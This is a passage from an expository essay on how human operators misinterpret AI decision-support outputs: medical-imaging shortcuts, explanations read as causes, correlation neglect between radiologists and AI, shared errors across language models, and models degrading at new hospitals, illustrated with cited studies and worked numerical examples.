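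Later studies found shortcuts within the images of a single disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that detected collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The network ranked scans of collapsed lungs above normal ones 94% of the time if there was a drain, but only 77% of the time if there wasn't. It was therefore worse at finding untreated patients, who most needed to be flagged.

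DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied partly on text markers and the patient's position. The networks performed much worse at hospitals that had supplied no training images.

A shortcut can produce the right label for the wrong reason, so a radiologist can't tell from a run of correct labels at one hospital whether the software will work at another.

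### Explanations that sound like causes

An explanation that reveals a marker or an asthma rule can help an expert catch this kind of mistake. But explanations also encourage people to see causes where the software has found only correlations. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier research showing that people prefer causal explanations and look for causes by asking what would have happened if something had been different. A counterfactual explanation answers this kind of question, but only about the software's output.

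Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse correlations with causes. They asked 93 people to advise a friend called Tom on how to raise his salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000 a year. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. The researchers had made up the list of factors, which ranged from likely causes of high pay, such as an advanced degree, to likely effects, such as renting a penthouse.

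Participants rated the extent to which they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The explanations raised the recommendations but had no detectable effect on the expectations. For example, people who read them were more willing than the second group to recommend buying a plant, but did not seem to have higher expectations of what plant owners earned. Recommendations for the two most plausible causes, a degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, were already high and did not change significantly.

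The effect was fairly small, and differences between groups explained about 3% of the variation in the answers. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to rule out a small change in expectations.

A second experiment with 271 people found the same effect of explanations. Half of each group also read a note about correlation and causation. In the group with explanations, the note warned that AI systems learn correlations, that these factors might not cause higher pay, and that the explanations described only the correlations. Among those who read this warning, recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen the prediction without explanations. But participants saw the note again before the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a single warning would last. Some participants may also have guessed from the note which answers Tešić and Hahn wanted.

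### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

People also draw unsupported conclusions about the software itself. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for software that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and another that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

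One explanation was a chart of how much the software relied on each feature overall. It did not show whether a higher value of a feature, such as body mass index, raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants correctly judged 68% of the statements that the chart settled but did much worse on those it left open. With counterfactual explanations, they correctly judged 53% of the settled statements and 39% of the open ones. Those who claimed to know the answer to an open question were, on the whole, more confident than those who realised that the explanation did not contain it.

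Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is limited. People found a display of the model's full structure hard to follow, but they did not do significantly better on the open statements about it than on those about the two easiest explanations.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about software that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw a feature attribution, which showed how features had raised or lowered one applicant's score, and four of them took it as a guide to how he should change those features. One said of the features that had lowered the score, "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a feature can also lower a score because its value is too high, as an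 applicant's debt might.

Seeing several explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes, and some participants used one explanation to support their misreading of another. The researchers call these explanations "leaky" because people need to know how a method works to understand what they can't conclude from its results, and they fill gaps in that knowledge with their own assumptions.

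An online experiment with 316 people measured how often participants recognised that an explanation could not answer a question. Some saw feature attributions, and others saw curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied.

| Help during practice | Recognised the limit (attributions) | Recognised the limit (curves) |
|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the limits | 50% | 34% |
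| Chatbot that also offered a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

Participants took the test without the chatbot, so they had learned something from it. The people with the fuller chatbot also did better on the questions they could answer from the explanations, so they weren't just replying "cannot tell" more often. But the test came right after the practice, and even a perfect score would have shown only that someone understood how the software behaves. An applicant who reads the curve correctly knows that paying more bills on time will raise his score, but the curve doesn't show whether it would also make him less likely to default.

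### How explanations change beliefs about the world

Explanations can also affect decisions that people later make without the machine. In the first experiment in *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 people repeatedly chose whether to invest money with a borrower, who could repay it or keep it. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness, and decided first alone, then with an AI system, then alone again. Some saw only the system's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, while others also saw a feature attribution.

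Predictions alone had no significant lasting effect on how people weighed the traits. After seeing explanations, people gave competitiveness about 149% more weight than before and patience 59% more, even when the system was no longer there. The explanations matched their existing belief that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay. The explanations also showed that agreeableness, the trait people had relied on most, hardly mattered. Participants gave it less weight while they could see the explanations, but went back to relying on it afterwards.

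These changes made their decisions worse. In the last stage, people who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The explanations had also made people rely too little on the system while it was available. When it predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them, and were right much less often. The prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so they were counting it against the borrower a second time.

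Bauer and colleagues studied 153 experts from the German property industry, who estimated the asking prices of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Beliefs about how much features such as a balcony added to the price shifted by an average of €299 per square metre among experts who saw explanations, and by about €165 among those who did not. Explanations influenced beliefs about 50% more when they agreed with the expert's earlier view on whether the feature raised or lowered the price. When experts had been confident in that view, explanations that agreed with it had about three times as much influence as those that disagreed.

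One of the features was the share of Green voters in the district. In the explanations, a high share added about €652 per square metre and a low share subtracted about €613. At the end, everyone estimated the price of a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz, per square metre | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
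|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions earlier | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and explanations earlier | €3,140 | €6,092 |

The experts who had seen explanations estimated a difference of €2,952 between the two kinds of district, more than twice the €1,265 difference in the explanations themselves. Green voters may be more common in districts that are expensive for other reasons, such as a central location, but their votes don't make flats expensive. The link between Green voters and prices could be weaker or absent in Chemnitz.

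The averages probably come from fewer than 20 people each, and the experts who had seen explanations were not measurably less accurate overall. The experiment also didn't test what participants thought causes high prices, so it shows that experts applied a correlation to a new market, but not that they believed it was causal.

### When a causal reading does harm

An operator who only needs a forecast can be wrong about causes without doing harm. A hospital manager may want to know how many pneumonia patients with asthma will die next winter if doctors treat them as before. For 1,000 patients, the model in the invented example forecasts 50 deaths, and the manager can plan for that number even if he believes asthma protects the lungs.

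*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg et al., 2015) compares deciding whether to carry an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. A good forecast is enough for the first decision, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain. Sending a low-risk patient home changes the patient's risk, so a forecast alone isn't enough for that decision, even though it looks like the umbrella one.

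Labelling a scan is like deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The radiologist's label doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. She doesn't need the software to have found a cause, but she needs to know whether it depends on a marker that the hospital is about to stop printing on its scans.

The same correlation can be useful for one of a caseworker's decisions and harmful for another. Suppose a family's risk score rises each time neighbours report concerns about a child, because such reports often follow real problems. The caseworker may reasonably use the score to decide which family to visit first. But if her office discouraged neighbours from reporting, the scores would fall without making any child safer.

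Retraining a model on new records doesn't necessarily fix a causal mistake. Suppose hospitals follow the pneumonia model for a year and send all patients with asthma home, where 20% die. A new version trained on that year's records will rate asthma as high risk, so doctors will go back to sending patients with asthma to intensive care, and their death rate will fall to 5%. The next version will then rate them as low risk again. Each version matches the records it was trained on but is wrong about the patients whom doctors treat on its advice.

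## Missing how the evidence hangs together

The value of one piece of evidence often depends on the others. Two facts may mean something only in combination, or two reports may both repeat a third. An operator who misses these connections can read every item correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The connections can be between features inside one system, between the machine's evidence and the operator's, or between the outputs of several machines.

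### Features that matter only in combination

Suppose a bank's software looks for stolen cards by comparing where a card was used with where the customer's phone is. If both are at home, the customer is shopping, and if both are abroad, the customer is travelling. A mismatch suggests that the card was stolen. In a simplified version, the four combinations of home and abroad are equally common and every mismatch is a fraud.

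| | Phone at home | Phone abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Card used at home | Genuine | Fraud |
| Card used abroad | Fraud | Genuine |

Half of the payments made with the card abroad are fraudulent, and so are half of those made with the card at home, so the card's location alone does not help identify fraud. The phone's location alone does not help either. An analyst who tested the features one at a time would discard both, although together they identify every fraud.

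Removing one feature at a time gives a different wrong impression. The system's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% whichever feature is removed. The two losses add up to 100 percentage points, but the features together improve on guessing by only 50.

A feature attribution has a similar problem. For a payment with the card abroad and the phone at home, the score is 1, compared with an average of 0.5. The attribution method SHAP adds the features in both possible orders. Adding the card's location first changes nothing, and adding it second raises the score by 0.5, so SHAP assigns it the mean of the two, 0.25. The phone's location also gets 0.25. An investigator who read these as separate contributions might expect a score of about 0.75 if the phone had been abroad too, but the score would be 0, and the card's location would get −0.25.

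Real features rarely interact this purely, because most of them also predict something on their own. But radiologists routinely deal with weaker interactions. For example, a shadow on the lung is much more worrying if last year's scan doesn't show it.

### Features that stand in for a missing one

Deleting a feature may change little if other features carry the same information, as with asthma and wheezing. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Bias in Bios*, using 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of classifier to predict each person's occupation from the biography after removing the opening sentence, which named it.

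The simplest classifier was based only on which words a biography contained. With names and pronouns in the text, it recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set and 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who used it to find surgeons would see too few women. All three classifiers tended to do worse for whichever gender was the minority in an occupation.

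The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The gaps between men and women narrowed, but some remained large. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much information about gender was left in the edited biographies by training further classifiers to guess it. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The simplest classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother". The network that predicted occupations also gave "women" more weight when it had no pronouns, which suggests that the word had partly replaced them.

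This doesn't prove that such words caused all the remaining gaps. The network also gave weight to "women" in occupations where it recognised both genders equally well. Men and women in the same occupation may specialise in different work, and so describe it differently.

It would be easy to delete "husband" too, but the researchers found too many words correlated with gender to delete them all. Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose half the biographies in a collection are of women, but women make up 55% of those containing a certain word. One such word raises the chance that the subject is a woman from 50% to 55%, and ten raise it to 88% if they are independent of each other.

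A recruiter who knows that the software never receives anyone's gender may conclude that it must treat men and women alike. A feature attribution might not correct this belief, because it could list ten words, each with a small contribution, without showing what they have in common.

### Two flags for one patient

The 88% would be too high if some of the ten words usually appeared together. The same problem arises when an operator adds a machine's output to her own judgement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't.

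Among 100,000 patients, 100 have the disease. The doctor flags 70 of them and 999 healthy people, so a patient the doctor flags has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor and the AI make their errors independently, they both flag 49 of the ill patients but only about 10 healthy people. A patient they both flag then has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

If the AI just repeats the doctor's answer, the second flag adds no evidence and the chance stays at 6.5%. Even a little repetition makes a large difference. The table is based on the assumption that the AI repeats the doctor's answer for some randomly chosen patients and judges the rest independently.

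| Share of patients for whom the AI repeats the doctor | Ill patients with two flags | Healthy people with two flags | Chance that a patient with two flags is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| 10% | 51 | 109 | 32% |
| 50% | 60 | 504 | 11% |
| All | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |

Independent false alarms almost never coincide, so even a few with a shared cause soon outnumber those that coincide by chance. The software and the radiologist reach their answers separately but from the same scan, so an old scar that resembles pneumonia can mislead them both.

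A doctor who takes two such flags as 83% proof commits correlation neglect, the error of treating two sources as independent when they draw on the same evidence. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann demonstrated it in experiments that did not involve AI.

### How a second opinion can do harm

Someone who used information correctly would never do worse, on average, with more of it, because she could ignore what was useless. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when people who neglect correlation do worse with an AI than without it.

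In the model, an operator estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, from many small clues of equal quality. She averages the clues she has, and the AI averages its own and reports the result. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already has:

λ = clues that both have / all the AI's clues.

The benefit of the AI is then the difference between two quantities:

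benefit = marginal value − behavioural penalty.

The marginal value of the AI's answer is how much it would reduce the expected error if the user made ideal use of it. The behavioural penalty is the extra error from the actual user combining the answer badly with her own evidence. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, she would do better without the AI.

In the model, the strength of evidence is its precision, 1 divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the operator's general knowledge, before she looks at the case, has a precision of 1. Her clues have a precision of 4, the AI's have a precision of 1, and the overlap is 0.9. For example, she might have 40 clues and the AI 10, nine of which she also has.

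Her expected squared error if she works alone is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.200. If she treats the AI's answer as independent, the error is

1/T + 2 × λ × (AI's precision) / T²,

where T is the sum of all three precisions, here 6. This gives 0.167 + 0.050 = 0.217, so the AI has made her worse. She also becomes overconfident. She expects an error of 0.167, as if she had 50 different clues, when she and the AI have only 41 between them.

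An ideal user would reach an error of 0.1995, so the AI's marginal value is 0.0005 and the behavioural penalty is 0.0172. If the AI showed the operator its one new clue instead of an average of all ten, the ideal error would fall to 1/5.1, or 0.196, and the marginal value would be almost eight times as large.

Whether an operator who neglects correlation should use the AI depends on the overlap and on how good the AI is. With the same figures for her knowledge and clues, the model gives these ranges for the AI's precision.

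| Overlap | Operator alone does best | Operator with AI does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Never | Below 9.3 | Above 9.3 |
| 0.6 | Below 1 | 1 to 5.4 | Above 5.4 |
| 0.9 | Below 4 | Never | Above 4 |

If the overlap is below one half, the AI always improves on what she does alone, however weak it is. Above one half, a weak AI does harm, and it has to become more precise before it helps. At high overlap, the combination is never the best choice. The cut-off is

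1/2 + (operator's precision) / (2 × (prior precision + operator's precision)),

which is exactly 0.9 in this example.

Improving an AI doesn't necessarily reduce its overlap with the operator. If developers improve it by gathering more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that the operator already has will stay about the same. A new kind of sensor could reduce that share.

Nobody has yet measured the overlap coefficient in a real workplace, and Amin and colleagues leave this to future research. They also assume an operator who knows exactly how good she and the AI are and whose only mistake is to treat the two as independent, although real operators make other mistakes too.

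### What radiologists did with an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals combine the two kinds of evidence. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

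The researchers used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. In another, 33 radiologists read every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so they could forget the AI's earlier answers. In the third, the other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

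No definitive test exists for most of the findings, so the researchers measured error as each answer's distance from the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, which may itself be wrong.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%.

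The average hides gains and losses. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a probability near zero and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. They can't simply have ignored the AI, because that would have left their accuracy unchanged.

To find out what they did instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the reported probabilities:

final log-odds = b × AI's evidence + d × own log-odds.

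The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. For an ideal user, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to her own. The researchers compared this way of counting the AI's evidence with one that ignores what the radiologist already knows. The second fitted the data much better, as it would under correlation neglect. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88.

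Correlation neglect can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a dense patch on a scan and puts the probability of the finding at 60%, while the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's score as separate evidence, she will raise her estimate, because 30% is above the 10% base rate. But the AI usually gives scans with such patches about 70%, so a score of 30% suggests that this patch is less serious than it looks, and she should lower her estimate.

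Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if the radiologists treated the AI as independent. The error, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, but no further than it should go | 25.1% | −0.095 |
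| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by each group's share, these changes almost cancel out, which is why the AI didn't help on average. The researchers estimate that an ideal user would have benefited in all three groups and reduced the error by about a third overall.

The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had studied 50 example cases with its output. Knowing that a source relies on the same image evidently isn't enough for people to account correctly for the overlap in evidence.

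Radiologists' two mistakes, trusting the AI too little and treating it as independent, can partly offset each other. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.9, an operator who gave the AI a quarter of the weight an independent source would deserve would lower her error from 0.217 to 0.200, no worse than working alone. With an overlap of 0.3, the same reduced weight would raise her error from 0.183 to 0.189. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate if they kept treating it as independent.

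The evidence that AI didn't help on average is stronger than the evidence about why. The researchers had not registered their analysis of the radiologists' reasoning in advance, and they compared only a few possible explanations. They ruled out one plausible alternative, that radiologists always report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, perhaps for fear of missing something. Radiologists following that rule would never have lowered an estimate, but the radiologists in the study did, on average, when the AI gave a probability near zero. The researchers take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had wrong beliefs about the AI.

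Radiologists also differed widely, and 48% improved with the AI. Since so few combined the evidence well, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI alone.

### When several machines agree

An operator who doubts one system may consult another. Suppose the hospital buys a second pneumonia product, also trained on scans with the portable machine's marker. If both products rely only on the marker, they will flag the same scans, and the chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia will still be 60% after the second flag.

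How often two systems make the same mistake depends on their error rates and on how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two systems that judge whether claims are true. If they wrongly accept shares p and q of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then they both accept

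p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

of the false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent systems would both accept 0.5% of them. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the worse system shares every error of the better one.

Choosing a second system from a different developer may help less than one would expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models, using simple classifiers that relied on each model's internal activity to judge whether claims were true. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The accuracy of the individual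 models mattered at least as much as whether they came from different families.

When language models fail on the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

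Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they err independently and pick wrong answers at random, about 2% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If they are instead both wrong on 10% of questions, and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, about 8% of the answers they agree on will be wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. But if the pattern is real, replacing two systems with more accurate ones reduces their errors but makes the remaining errors more alike.

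Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts their average error correlation, r, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, it gives 2.18. However many similar models someone added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

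All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Some of the 29 unanimous errors may be debatable, since the test took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and included many ambiguous sentences. Agreement was still informative, because the models' majority answer was right only 72% of the time across all items. An operator would therefore be wrong to ignore the agreement or to treat it as nine independent votes.

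Larger and newer collections of models show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 5.2% of the questions, all 67 were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. A statistical model that already allowed for correlated errors predicted only 2.3%.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, ran a small test of seven AI systems on 32 real medical cases, most of them in orthopaedics. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Doctors had picked cases they expected to defeat pattern recognition, so ordinary patients' cases would probably produce far fewer shared failures. But a patient who took such a case to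 several chatbots could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

Machines fail together partly because they are trained similarly, but also because some cases are hard for everyone. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs on the same collection of skin images. All five designs misclassified the same 823 images. If every image were equally difficult, chance would have produced between 0 and 3 such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then judged 190 of these images and 80 that all the networks had got right. They were correct 29.6% of the time on the images the networks had misclassified and 66.2% of the time on the others.

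Wrong labels are an unlikely explanation. The researchers could trace the labels of 254 of the difficult images, and tissue examination had confirmed 245 of those labels. Some of the images were blurred, and a network trained on entirely different data might have failed on those too.

The dermatologists' results show that a person doesn't necessarily provide an independent check either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. It adds that current reporting standards for clinical AI don't seem to require measuring how often clinicians and systems fail on the same cases. Without that figure, a radiologist can't work out how much more confident she should be when the software agrees with her.

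## Overlooking factors absent from the training data

An operator can contribute most when she has information the AI lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists became slightly more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. But the operator has to realise that a fact is missing from the AI's input, and then judge whether it matters enough to overrule the output.

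### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. It has no term for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the records used to build it had one.

Meehl did not want people to overrule formulas freely. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he explained that a broken leg is a safe exception because anyone can check for it, it almost always keeps people from going out, and the prediction needs no doubtful theory. A doctor's hunch that a patient is unusually resilient has none of these advantages. With Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl later warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians see too many exceptions, so their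 changes to a formula's conclusions are wrong more often than right.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. In ten cases, a fact like the broken leg makes it wrong, and in the rest it is right 80% of the time. An operator overrules it in all ten and in 60 others where she wrongly thinks she has found an exception. She corrects 22 errors (the ten, plus 12 by luck) and introduces 48 new ones, so she would have made 26 fewer mistakes by never overruling the formula. She would break even if three in eight of her overrides involved real exceptions. If the formula were right 95% of the time, the share would have to be nearly half.

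Early evidence supports the warning. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of a study in which 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 university students. The counsellors interviewed each student for at least 45 minutes and had several test results. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school rank had a smaller average error and beat 11 of the 14 counsellors. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula, although the statistical evidence for this was borderline. The weakest counsellors did benefit from the formula, and predicted as well as the best ones when they could use it.

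In the preface to a 1996 edition, Meehl wrote that informal judgement had beaten the statistical method in no more than 5% of 136 studies. These results show that most of what an expert learns in an interview is not a good reason to override the statistical prediction. But they are averages over mostly ordinary cases, so they don't show that people should ignore a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

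### When nobody recorded the factor

If the system never receives a factor, it gives the same score to two cases that differ only in that factor. Suppose a child-welfare hotline uses a risk score based on government records. Among families with a certain history, one caller in 20 describes an immediate danger to a child. Of the families in those calls, 80% turn out to need help, compared with 10% of the others. A system that has the history but not the call will give every one of these families a score of

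0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%.

The score is perfectly calibrated, since 13.5% of the families do need help, but it is far too low for some and somewhat too high for the rest. In general, the system learns the average

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z | X),

where X stands for the recorded features and z for the missing factor. A caseworker who has heard the call knows z and can do better than the average.

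A caseworker can also overcorrect, because other features may partly stand in for the missing one, as "husband" did for gender in the biographies. If callers mostly describe immediate danger in families that the police have visited before, and the records include police visits, the score already reflects some of that danger. If she then raises the score for the full danger described in the call, she will count part of that danger twice.

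### When the value is new

A system may receive a factor but meet a value that never occurred in training. Suppose a hospital's software estimates the risk of a severe infection from one blood test. Results in the training data ranged from 0 to 100, and the software learned the formula

log-odds = −2 + 0.04 × result.

This gives a score of 50% for a result of 50 and 88% for a result of 100. The hospital then switches to a laboratory that reports the same test in smaller units, so a result of 30 is now reported as 300. The correct score for this patient is 31%, but the log-odds are now 10 and the software displays more than 99.99%.

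No patient in the training data had a result above 100, so the data doesn't support such certainty about a result of 300. The score is high because 300 is far from 50, the point where the formula favours neither answer. The number of training examples near 300 doesn't affect it. A formula built from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the result is above 80, would treat 300 exactly like 100. With either formula, the doctor would get no warning that the value was new.

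Neural networks can behave like the first formula. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of network gives some answer with almost total confidence if its input moves far enough from the training data in almost any direction. Pixel brightness is limited, so an image can't move arbitrarily far, but networks can also give wrong answers about images with high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people but that a network labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They searched for such images deliberately, so an unusual scan will not necessarily have the same effect.

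A fixed list of possible answers can also produce high scores. Suppose an analyst's software can label a vehicle only as a tank or a truck. It computes a raw total for each label and converts the totals into percentages that add up to 100. Shown a fishing boat, it might compute 6 for "tank" and 2 for "truck". The usual conversion gives

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e²) = 98% for "tank".

Totals of −6 and −10 would also give 98%, because only the difference between them counts. The score means that "tank" fits much better than "truck", even if neither fits well. An analyst who reads it as a 98% chance that the object is a tank assumes that the software's categories cover everything the object could be.

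A combination of values can be new even when each value is familiar. If all the young patients in the training data were thin and all the heavy patients were old, the software has no evidence about heavy young patients. The radiologist's record of how the software has performed is little help, since she will have seen few such patients.

### When the relation has changed

Sometimes the inputs look ordinary, but the outcome they used to predict has become more or less likely. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain pattern of shadows had pneumonia when the hospital collected the training scans. A new virus then spreads that causes the same shadows without pneumonia, and the share falls to 30%. The software still gives these patients a score of 0.60. A program that checked for unusual scans would find nothing wrong, because the new scans resemble the training scans.

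Confirmed diagnoses would reveal the change. If 60% of patients with a score of 0.60 still had pneumonia, the radiologist should expect 12 cases among 20 such patients, and the chance of seeing six or fewer would be below 1%. But detecting a fall from 60% to 55% would take several hundred confirmed diagnoses. A radiologist who has read about the virus can be more careful from the first day, because she can use information that appeared after the training data was collected.

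### What happened to deployed systems in new places

Hospitals run into these problems with commercial products. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American medical-records company Epic, uses patients' records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model would score a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021 and found a figure of 63%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 47% to 83% across several outside tests.

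Some of this range may come from how researchers tested the model. It updates each patient's score repeatedly, and judging it by the highest score of a patient's stay can give a different result from judging it by every score. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) covers five of Epic's models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments rather than sepsis, and finds that their results in real hospitals were lower than the company's own figures and varied widely.

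Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found much better figures, between 82% and 92%. Results still differed considerably between institutions, and only a small share of the alerts were correct. A doctor who moved between these hospitals could not assume that the same product would be equally accurate.

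In breast screening, the factor absent from the training data can be the X-ray equipment. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (2026) examined 498 X-ray systems in the United Kingdom and found differences in their image-processing software, settings and radiation doses. The software versions also changed over time, so developers are likely to train AI on images from older versions than hospitals now use. The audit did not measure how much these differences affect AI. But *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) compared three devices and found that setting a separate threshold for each reduced the number of mammograms flagged by nearly a third.

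A system that does well on old images can still have this problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's system found 54.1% of cancers in 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, while the first human reader found 43.7% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. When the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset its threshold. A radiologist would have had little chance of noticing this shift from single images. She can see that a patient is a child or has had surgery, but mammograms that look alike to her may differ in ways that change the system's score.

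### Averaging with the machine

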